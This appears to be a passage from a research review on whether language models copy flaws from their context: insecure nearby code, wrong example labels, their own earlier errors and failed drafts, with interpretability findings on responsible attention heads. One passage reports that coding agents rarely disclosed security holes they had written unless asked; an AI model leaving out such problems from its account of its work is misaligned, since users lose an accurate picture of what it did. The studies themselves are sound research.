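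The difference was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where an agent has to read the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues made 20 pairs of tasks from five projects. In each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Each agent attempted every task five times, and an attempt succeeded if the project built and a known attack failed to crash it. All five agents did worse in the insecure version, including those built on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower, with an average of 35.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

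The 35.4-point difference includes the help from good examples, which accounted for more than half of the difference in the web tasks. The C and C++ projects have no neutral baseline, because the task makes no sense without the surrounding code. If the split is similar there, insecure code alone accounts for considerably less than 35 points. There were also only 20 pairs, all from places where the project had similar code for an agent to follow.

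Instructions again helped but did not solve the problem. With a general reminder to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure C and C++ projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code also narrowed the gap for every agent, but a gap of at least 11 points remained with either instruction. In the web tasks, agents also benefited less from secure nearby code when given this warning than when told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on all nearby code, rather than avoiding only the bad parts.

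Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents to check the vulnerable code they had just written for the C and C++ projects. The agents found the security hole in 64% to 76% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project in at least 75% of cases. Explanations given afterwards can be wrong, but these agree with the experiment, in which changing that code changed the outcome. The agents seldom mentioned the problem without being asked. When Claude Opus 5.5 had written vulnerable code, it warned of the hole in its closing message 12% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

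Not every study finds that buggy code in the prompt leads to buggier code. In *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, models that read corrected versions of 200 vulnerable functions reproduced the vulnerabilities at least as often as models that read the originals. But the study had no group that worked without an example, so it doesn't show whether reading either version made a difference. Sun and colleagues' result deserves more weight for coding agents, because they tested the code with real attacks and found the same effect in every agent.

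Translation between programming languages is another possible exception. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) describes an experiment by Feischl and Kern on "code smells", which are surface signs of poor design such as duplicated logic. The models didn't carry smells over from the original program. Their translations had smells typical of the new language, which the models had presumably learned in training. An agent adding to a project has more reason to match the surrounding code than a translator has to preserve the original's smells.

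### Poor structure and unrequested repairs

Security holes are convenient to study because an attack either works or fails. It is harder to measure whether an agent adds messy code to a messy project, but *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) came close. Trivedi and Schmitt, who work at the code-quality software company SonarSource, built clean and messy versions of six repositories, keeping each pair's behavior identical. The messy versions had problems such as duplicated logic, dead code and very long functions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version.

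The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean repositories and 92.1% in the messy ones. In clean code, it used about 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. So untidy but correct code made the agent use more tokens and revisit its edits more, but didn't make the result fail more often. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that agents pick up particular flaws that apply to the task and don't become careless in general. But Trivedi and Schmitt didn't assess how tidy the new code was, and code that passes every test can still be hard to maintain.

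Code tends to get worse as agents repeatedly build on it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Asking for better quality made the initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline. The agents may be matching the quality of the code they have already written, or the decline may happen because any program gets harder to organise as it grows. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replace the agent's code with a clean version halfway through and see whether the decline continues at the same rate.

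Evidence from real projects is mixed. One study in Kadam's review found a lasting rise in code complexity and automatic warnings after projects adopted Cursor. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in large-scale design problems after Java projects adopted agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five agents with a matched set from people, and found that the agents' changes had 37% lower odds of containing a sign of a security problem. These figures are averages, so an agent could write safer code than people do overall and still write its worst code in the worst repositories.

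There is less evidence on whether agents repair existing flaws without being asked. In 387 pull requests that changed build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program, *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that agents introduced new problems but also removed some old ones. Those removals are evidence of unrequested repair only if the task didn't call for them. In a controlled experiment, researchers could plant a bug next to an unrelated task and record whether the agent fixes it, reports it or leaves it alone. They could also give an agent existing tests that barely check anything and see whether it writes more like them. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Trivedi and Schmitt measured how agents respond to unrelated bugs or whether they copy weak tests.

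## Do models copy wrong labels from examples, and what happens inside them?

When a model writes buggy code, it is often hard to tell which line of the context it copied, if any. Labelled examples are simpler to study because a label is either right or wrong, the model has only a few to choose from, and a researcher can change the labels without changing anything else in the prompt. The table shows four ways to label the three film reviews that open the earlier prompt.

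| Review | Correct | Random (one possible draw) | Half-correct | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm, funny and well acted" | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| "I left after an hour" | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| "The best film of the year" | positive | negative | negative | negative |

Random labels come from a coin toss for each review. A half-correct prompt has right labels on half its examples and wrong labels on the rest, or as close to half as possible when there are only three. Permuted labels follow a consistent wrong rule. With two labels, the rule swaps them. With more, it might label every sports article "business" and every business article "science".

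### Why did early studies disagree?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source often lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer.

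The data behind the claim that labels hardly matter included an exception. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10% in classification when every label was wrong. Later studies found larger losses from consistently wrong labels, which seemed to contradict the claim.

Most of the conflict disappears when we distinguish random labels from flipped ones. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are right, so they favour neither the usual rule nor its opposite. The model can still rely on what it learned in training about words such as "funny". Flipped labels all support the opposite rule, so each further example adds evidence for it.

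Random labels can do harm, though. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the test with Llama and Falcon models in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, adding examples until the prompt was full. They also measured the probability that a model gave to the right label, which can fall a long way before the model's answer changes. Llama 2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, its average log probability for the right label fell by 0.51, so the probability typically shrank by about 40%. The models generally became less certain as random labels accumulated. The author-inference account predicts this, because the next label from someone who labels at random is unpredictable.

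Kossen and colleagues gave four possible reasons why the earlier study found so little. It looked only at the model's top answer, it usually used at most 16 examples, only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and on some tasks the models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels.

### Larger models follow flipped labels more closely

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the example labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples for each label. They always scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its normal score, while one that followed the flipped labels would fall well below the 50% expected from guessing.

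Small models' scores stayed fairly flat. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped, so it gave the flipped answer more than three quarters of the time. Even the largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to about 50%.

The effect of instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions, is less clear. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. But text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, was also trained to follow instructions, and it followed the flipped labels closely. The PaLM comparison is more reliable because the two models in each pair share a base model.

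*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that flipped labels affected larger models more, with and without instruction tuning. It used 1,000 test prompts per dataset, ten times as many as Wei and colleagues. The change with size is probably gradual, since Kossen and colleagues found that small models also shifted their probabilities towards flipped labels. Large models gave flipped answers with less confidence than normal ones, even when the prompt had no room for more examples.

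### What if the user wants the flipped labels?

Wei and colleagues treat the drop to 22.5% as a sign of ability, because the model has learned a new rule from its prompt. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) also counts it as a success that models follow flipped labels more often after being trained to treat labels as arbitrary symbols. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, but "yes" and "no" are swapped, so the ordinary answer counts as wrong.

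Unusual labels, like odd-looking code, may be a convention or a mistake. A clinic might mark a message "positive" when it reports a symptom, so that "I feel much worse" counts as positive. But someone could also produce the same labels by accidentally swapping two spreadsheet columns. A model that follows the labels is matching the quality of its context only if they are a mistake.

Scattered mistakes are less ambiguous, because a user who labels seven reviews correctly and one wrongly almost certainly wants the model to follow the seven. Experiments with half-correct labels, or with a single wrong one, are therefore better evidence of quality-matching than experiments with flipped labels, even if accuracy drops less.

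### GPT-J and 40 wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested several kinds of wrong label and then looked inside the models. They used 14 datasets of short texts, for tasks such as detecting hate speech, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and sorting news by topic. They sampled 1,000 sequences for each model and dataset, and varied the number of examples from 0 to 40 for most models.

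Models often favour one label regardless of the text. To correct for this in two-label tasks, the researchers counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct label a higher probability than its median probability for that label across the dataset. GPT-J averaged 65.5% on this measure with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones, a gap of 28 points. With 40 examples, random labels lowered its score by 15 points and half-correct labels by 12. The 12-point drop is the clearest sign of an unwanted effect, because a user who gets half the labels right is unlikely to be teaching a new rule.

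To distinguish copying from confusion, Halawi and colleagues used the nine datasets with more than two labels, where a wrong answer can be either the label the permuted rule calls for or some other label. GPT-J chose the permuted label more often as they added examples. After 40 examples, it chose that label twice as often as at the start, which suggests copying.

### How the logit lens works

GPT-J computes its answer in 28 layers. To find where the wrong label becomes the model's answer, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows the answer a model would give if it stopped after an earlier layer.

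1. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that vector.
2. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.
3. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the vector from an earlier layer ℓ:

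   logits after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the rescaling and W is the matrix.
4. The researcher compares the scores for the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and repeats this for every layer.

Unlike the linear probes in the chess studies, the logit lens doesn't require training a new classifier. If it produces the right label from a middle layer, the label is already in a form that the model's own output stage can decode. Its results for early layers can be noisy, however, because the model normally applies its output stage only at the end.

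In the first half of GPT-J's layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples had correct or permuted labels. The two accuracies then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this point the critical layer. After it, accuracy tended to rise when the labels were correct and fall when they were permuted. They call it "overthinking" when the later layers make an answer worse.

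The table shows the average accuracy of three models with all their layers and with the later ones removed. The researchers cut GPT-J off after layer 16, GPT-2 XL after layer 30 and GPT-NeoX after layer 32.

| Model | Permuted labels, all layers | Permuted labels, later layers removed | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
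| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J gained 10 points with permuted labels and lost less than 2 with correct ones. Like the skill vector in the chess models, this change inside the network produced better answers than the model gave by default. But GPT-J's 47.7% is still far below the 64.0% that the same layers reached with correct labels, so its middle layers don't contain an intact answer. The other two models' gains are small compared with the standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure. Still, the researchers found some overthinking in all 11 models they tested, including Llama 2 7B and three instruction-tuned ones.

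### False induction heads

Attention heads pass information between tokens. Removing only the heads in GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy with permuted labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing those layers entirely.

Earlier research had identified induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If A is followed by B in a text and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with wrong labels, which they called false induction heads. In one of their prompts, tomato, garlic and kale all have the label "sport". When the model reaches "beet", a false induction head attends to the labels of the earlier vegetables and makes the model more likely to predict "sport".

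To find such heads, they gave each one a score:

score = attention to labels of the same class − (attention to labels of other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

For "beet", the first term covers the labels that follow other vegetables, and the second covers those that follow animals and sports. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

They then zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. Across the 14 datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels. Accuracy with correct labels fell by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only a toy task with vegetables, animals and sports, so the same heads must contribute to copying in many kinds of text.

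Removing the five heads worked less well on scattered mistakes, closing only 15% of the gap when half the labels were correct. The heads therefore explain a good part of how GPT-J follows a consistent wrong rule, but much less of how it copies scattered mistakes, the case where copying is most clearly unwanted.

### Would removing these heads cost useful abilities?

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task in which the correct answer is one more than the true sum. They gave models examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3. A model that has learned the rule answers 7. All six of their models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, learned the rule to some extent, and two were almost perfect after eight examples.

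Gemma 2 9B reached 86% accuracy on off-by-one addition with 16 examples. Ye and colleagues traced much of this to six attention heads in its later layers. At the last equals sign, these heads attend to the answers in the earlier sums, and each passes on part of the rule to add one. For example, one head raises the score of the normal answer plus one, and another lowers the score of the normal answer. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, Gemma's accuracy fell to 0%, and it answered every sum in the ordinary way. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed very little.

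The same heads also helped with other tasks, including a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet and addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 = 43. Removing the heads substantially reduced accuracy on both. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that removing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could also damage its useful abilities.

Halawi and colleagues' small loss of 1.3 points doesn't answer this objection, because they measured it on prompts with correct labels, where the model has no unusual rule to learn. However, the two studies examined different models, and nobody has shown that GPT-J's five heads also help it with ciphers. The ability that might be lost can also be modest. Even with its heads intact, Gemma got only about 15% of the base-8 sums right when the answer differed from ordinary addition.

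The addition study also suggests another explanation for overthinking. To answer 7 when the normal sum is 6, a model first needs to compute 6, and to give a review the flipped label, it first needs to work out the true one. We would therefore expect a right answer in the middle layers of any model that applies an unusual rule in a second step, whether or not the user wants that rule. This answer shows that the model can compute the ordinary label, but whether that counts as a capability depends on how one defines capability.

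### Tests on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly used open-weight models with no more than 14 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the largest assistants of late 2026. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with correct and inverted labels. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correctly labeled examples from SST-2 and 47.4% with eight inverted ones, which is about the level of guessing. Unlike text-davinci-002, it did not adopt the opposite rule.

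On tasks with more than two labels, we can check whether this model copied the inverted labels. On a set of news articles with four topics, 56.1% of its answers were wrong, and 20.8% of all its answers matched the inverted rule. These matches made up 37% of its errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong topics. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the shares were 66% and 52%, compared with 50% for an even spread. With eight examples, much of the damage looks more like confusion than copying. GPT-J's preference for the permuted label grew with the number of examples, so the difference from GPT-J may come partly from this model's shorter prompts.

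Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then asked about a description of a dog. All six base models scored 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% with a balanced mix of labels. In a version with four animals, three models scored 78% to 92% with balanced labels, 45% to 73% with random labels and 0% when every label was the same. Identical labels again did more harm than random ones, although random labels lowered scores more here than in the 2022 study.

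When the examples had varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Liu argues that this result contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because nonsense words don't correspond to any sensible task. But the result fits author inference well, since a person who has written eight nonsense labels will probably write a ninth.

The same study used the logit lens on Llama 3.2 1B and found the right answer almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, even when every example said "cat", but 0% of the time by layer 14. Liu's accuracy figures cover only one class of test item, such as descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also score 100%. This makes the result hard to interpret, although it looks like a much stronger case of overthinking than GPT-J's. An experiment on attention heads in Pythia-1B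 is easier to interpret. Setting the output of heads that promote the repeated label to zero didn't restore the right answer, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels, which supports the warning that such heads are also useful.

A correction may help more if it comes late in the prompt. Liu found that one corrective example placed just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first had no effect. In 2023, Kossen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they switched between normal and flipped labels halfway through a prompt. In both orders, the models leaned towards the rule used in the second half.

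The clearest test puts a single wrong example among correct ones. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports several results from this kind of test. In one task, models had to work out a hidden arithmetic operation from solved sums, one of which used a different operation. In another, they had to learn the meanings of invented words. Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, one wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct.

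When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B used the bad example's operation 81% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B used it 71% of the time. If the models were choosing only among addition, subtraction and multiplication, a random wrong operation would match the bad example's 50% of the time, so copying probably explains a good part of these errors, but not all. The researchers also found that some attention heads in the early and middle layers attend too much to examples in certain positions, while others in the late layers shift support from the correct operation to the wrong one. Masking a small number of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

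Most language models are transformers, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with other designs, such as Mamba, also learned flipped labels from their prompts.

Users could try to remove the ambiguity by stating what the labels mean, but models don't treat such statements as fixed rules. Kossen and colleagues found that telling models the labels were flipped helped them follow the flipped rule at first, but made no difference once the prompt contained enough examples. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". This raised the average probability of the newly assigned word from 0% to 59% in sentences where it would normally make no sense. A single later sentence that used "mouse"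 in its ordinary way reversed the model's preference.

A reader might also take that later sentence as a sign that the instruction no longer applied. Following repeated examples that contradict an explicit instruction is harder to justify. According to Goworek and Dubossarsky, a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller found that models can stop following the instruction and follow the examples instead, and that scores on standard capability tests poorly predict which models will do this.

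## Do models repeat errors from their own earlier attempts?

In a long task, much of what a model reads is its own work. A coding agent on its fiftieth step sees the edits, notes and command results from the previous forty-nine. If it matches the quality of this material, an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

Errors add up even if they have no influence on each other. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong completes 100 steps without an error in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its runs, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how many steps H a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

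H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has the same chance of completing 693.

Now suppose that each error adds 2 percentage points to the error rate of every later step. The share of flawless runs is still 37%, because the error rate doesn't change until the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 3.1 across all runs, and from 1.6 to 4.9 in runs with at least one error. Researchers therefore have to look at what happens after the first error to find out whether models repeat their errors.

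In this example, correct steps have no effect on the error rate. Under the author-inference formula, correct steps would lower it, so errors would cluster in a few runs without becoming more common overall.

### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so simple that any failure would come from repeating it many times. They gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user sends a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. A turn counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so each mistake counts only once.

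Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversations went on. The models might have been struggling with the length of the conversation or matching their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

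To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, past mistakes can't explain a drop since the first turn, so the researchers attributed it to length. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong replies rises, the mistakes must be the cause, because the length is the same.

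Both effects appeared. The paper shows the accuracies at turn 100 only as graphs, but they clearly show that the next reply was less accurate when the history contained more errors. Larger models coped better with length, and with an error-free history, very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But self-conditioning was stronger in larger models. As with Codex, that may be partly because a model close to 100% has more accuracy to lose.

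The models had little to copy in this experiment, because a wrong total from turn 60 isn't a plausible answer at turn 100, whereas a wrong label from one film review can easily be reused for the next. The extra mistakes therefore look like a general drop in accuracy, the looser form of quality-matching. Author inference could explain this drop, since the earlier mistakes appear in the assistant's own replies and it can't attribute them to someone else. Confusion could also explain it, because a history of wrong totals might make it less clear what the model is supposed to add.

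Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have treated each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier totals. The models didn't need those totals because every word the user had sent was still in the conversation.

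Asking for reasoning was less effective. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still did worse after a history with errors. Telling them to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed. Gemma 3 12B did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns, although this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

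### Wrong drafts of hard problems

Adding small numbers is easy for a reasoning model. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, ran a harder test by showing 11 reasoning models failed solutions to the same problems they had to solve. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics problems, the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Redux, a code-reasoning test called CRUXEval-I, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. GPT-5 and two Gemini models took only the mathematics tests, because of the cost.

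Cheng and colleagues put one or two wrong drafts in each prompt. The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so a model often saw another model's failed attempt rather than its own. The researchers removed the reasoning from the drafts and kept only problems that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They instructed the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution if the draft was wrong.

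| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AIME24 (mathematics) | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5, HMMT25 (mathematics) | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME24 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.2% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT24 (mathematics) | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

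Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics tests, and often more on the other tasks. GPT-5 lost almost nothing on AIME24, where its drop with one draft was a single answer out of 160 (16 answers to each of ten problems), but it lost 6 points on HMMT25. A few weak models improved slightly on HMMT24, perhaps because even a failed draft by a stronger model contained useful steps.

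GPT-OSS-20B's drop on AIME24 is the most striking result, but the wrong draft explains only part of it. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft, the model's score rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, still about 11 points below its score with no draft. The instruction didn't always lower scores, though. On GPQA, Nemotron-32B scored 10 points higher with it than without it.

Extra text may also lower scores regardless of its quality. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly when the prompt contains extra text, and that asking them to reason more thoroughly doesn't fully counteract this. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include harmless text of the same length as the drafts, so the scores alone can't rule out this explanation. Their evidence that the drafts' content influenced the models comes from the Game of 24.

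### Measuring resemblance in the Game of 24

In this puzzle, the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number exactly once. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces one number or operation.

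Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4, which makes 10.

| New answer | Result | Changes needed | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 | 24 | One + becomes × | 1 |
| ((1 × 2) × 3) × 4 | 24 | Three + become × | 3 |

Both answers are correct, so a short distance is a sign of influence, not necessarily of failure. Some resemblance will also occur by chance, since every answer uses the same four numbers. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared each draft with answers the model wrote after reading it and answers the model wrote without seeing it. The answers written after reading the draft were clearly closer to it, even when the researchers removed a line from the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

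### What if the model knows that the draft is wrong?

If models followed wrong drafts only because they failed to notice the mistakes, a warning should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried a prompt that repeatedly described the draft's final answer as incorrect and told the model not to copy it. They also picked out the answers from the main experiment in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

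| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, judged wrong by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME24 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% | 70.3% |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME24 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B did no better on AIME24 when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and still did badly when it had identified the error on its own. But in both cases it had to write out a check of the draft, and that requirement had accounted for much of the original drop in its accuracy.

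Qwen3-32B's results on the Game of 24 are better evidence. Dropping the instruction to check made little difference there, yet the model scored 18 points below its clean-context baseline when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and 8 points below it when the model judged the draft wrong itself. The 8 points may well understate the effect, because the model probably does better than average in runs where it spots the error. For the same reason, Nemotron-32B's 93.3% doesn't show that wrong drafts help it.

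Labelling the draft as wrong helped in many cases. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models that took this test scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Ruling out one option makes a multiple-choice question easier, although on GPQA the same hint didn't raise any model's score above its no-draft baseline. In the Game of 24, even with the label, the models' answers were closer to the drafts than answers written without a draft were.

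### Cleaning the context

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to start over after a wrong draft. They also tested two ways of cleaning up the draft before the model used it.

- **REVISE:** the model first rewrites the draft to correct its mistakes. It then solves the problem with the revised draft in its context.
- **FILTER:** the model first outlines a strategy without seeing the draft. It then picks out the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy, and solves the problem with only those steps in its context.

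The table compares them with the original wrong draft, in each case without the instruction to check it.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | REVISE | FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT25 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval-I | 75.8% | 54.0% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 39.1% |

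On GPQA, FILTER recovered about five sixths of GPT-OSS-20B's loss, and REVISE a third. FILTER usually did better, probably because the model plans its strategy before the draft can influence it, while a model that revises a draft is still working from the mistake. But on MMLU-Redux, neither method brought Qwen3-32B close to its baseline. Both methods also run the model two or three times for each answer, and the extra runs may explain scores above the baseline, such as Nemotron-32B's on HMMT25.

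Many systems skip the cleaning and repeatedly ask a model to improve its last answer. Cheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, putting each of the model's own answers into the context for its next attempt. Some of those answers were correct, but accuracy still gradually fell. When they instead had the model solve each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily as they added attempts. They had picked one of the models that wrong drafts affected most, so others may not decline in the same way.

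### Why do the two studies disagree about reasoning?

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but most models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment still did worse, even though all of them reasoned. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, since both studies included Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. A reasoning model can ignore the wrong totals and add up the numbers again, but Cheng and colleagues told the model to go through the wrong draft line by line. The draft also contains a whole argument that the model can adopt, while a wrong total contains none. Addition is easy for a model with time to reason, whereas Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose problems that strong models often fail, and a model that can't solve a problem itself has more reason to rely on the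 draft. The mistakes also appeared in the assistant's earlier replies in one study and in the user's message in the other, and models may treat user and assistant errors differently.

The results are consistent if reasoning protects a model against careless mistakes on other problems but not against a wrong solution to the problem it is solving. Neither study tested this directly, but researchers could by showing a reasoning model wrong solutions to other hard problems, as Chen and colleagues did with Codex. If its score stayed at the baseline, the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiment would come from seeing a wrong solution to the same problem.

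A newer experiment suggests that repeating an answer and failing to find a better one are partly separate problems. *AhaPro* (2026) tested two recent reasoning models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. It interrupted the models after a wrong answer and removed their earlier reasoning. The models then stuck to that answer less often, by 32 and 39 percentage points. But they found the right answer only slightly more often, and made more mistakes on puzzles where they had been on the right track. In a test with only 20 attempts per condition, *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) likewise found that a fresh context changed how an agent failed without making it succeed more often.

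### Agents that act on their mistakes

An agent's mistakes can persist outside its context, in a file, a database or a booking. They also come with feedback, such as an error message from a failed command. We might expect that message to stop the agent from repeating the command.

Error feedback can make very small models more likely to repeat a mistake. Gumaan (2026) studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in *Feedback That Backfires*. When the context contained a failed command and its error message, the probability that a model would choose the same command from four options rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't mention success or failure, so it came from the text of the command rather than from a misunderstanding of the error. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help,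 but replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the effect. Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition, because the model was then back in the exact situation in which it had made the mistake.

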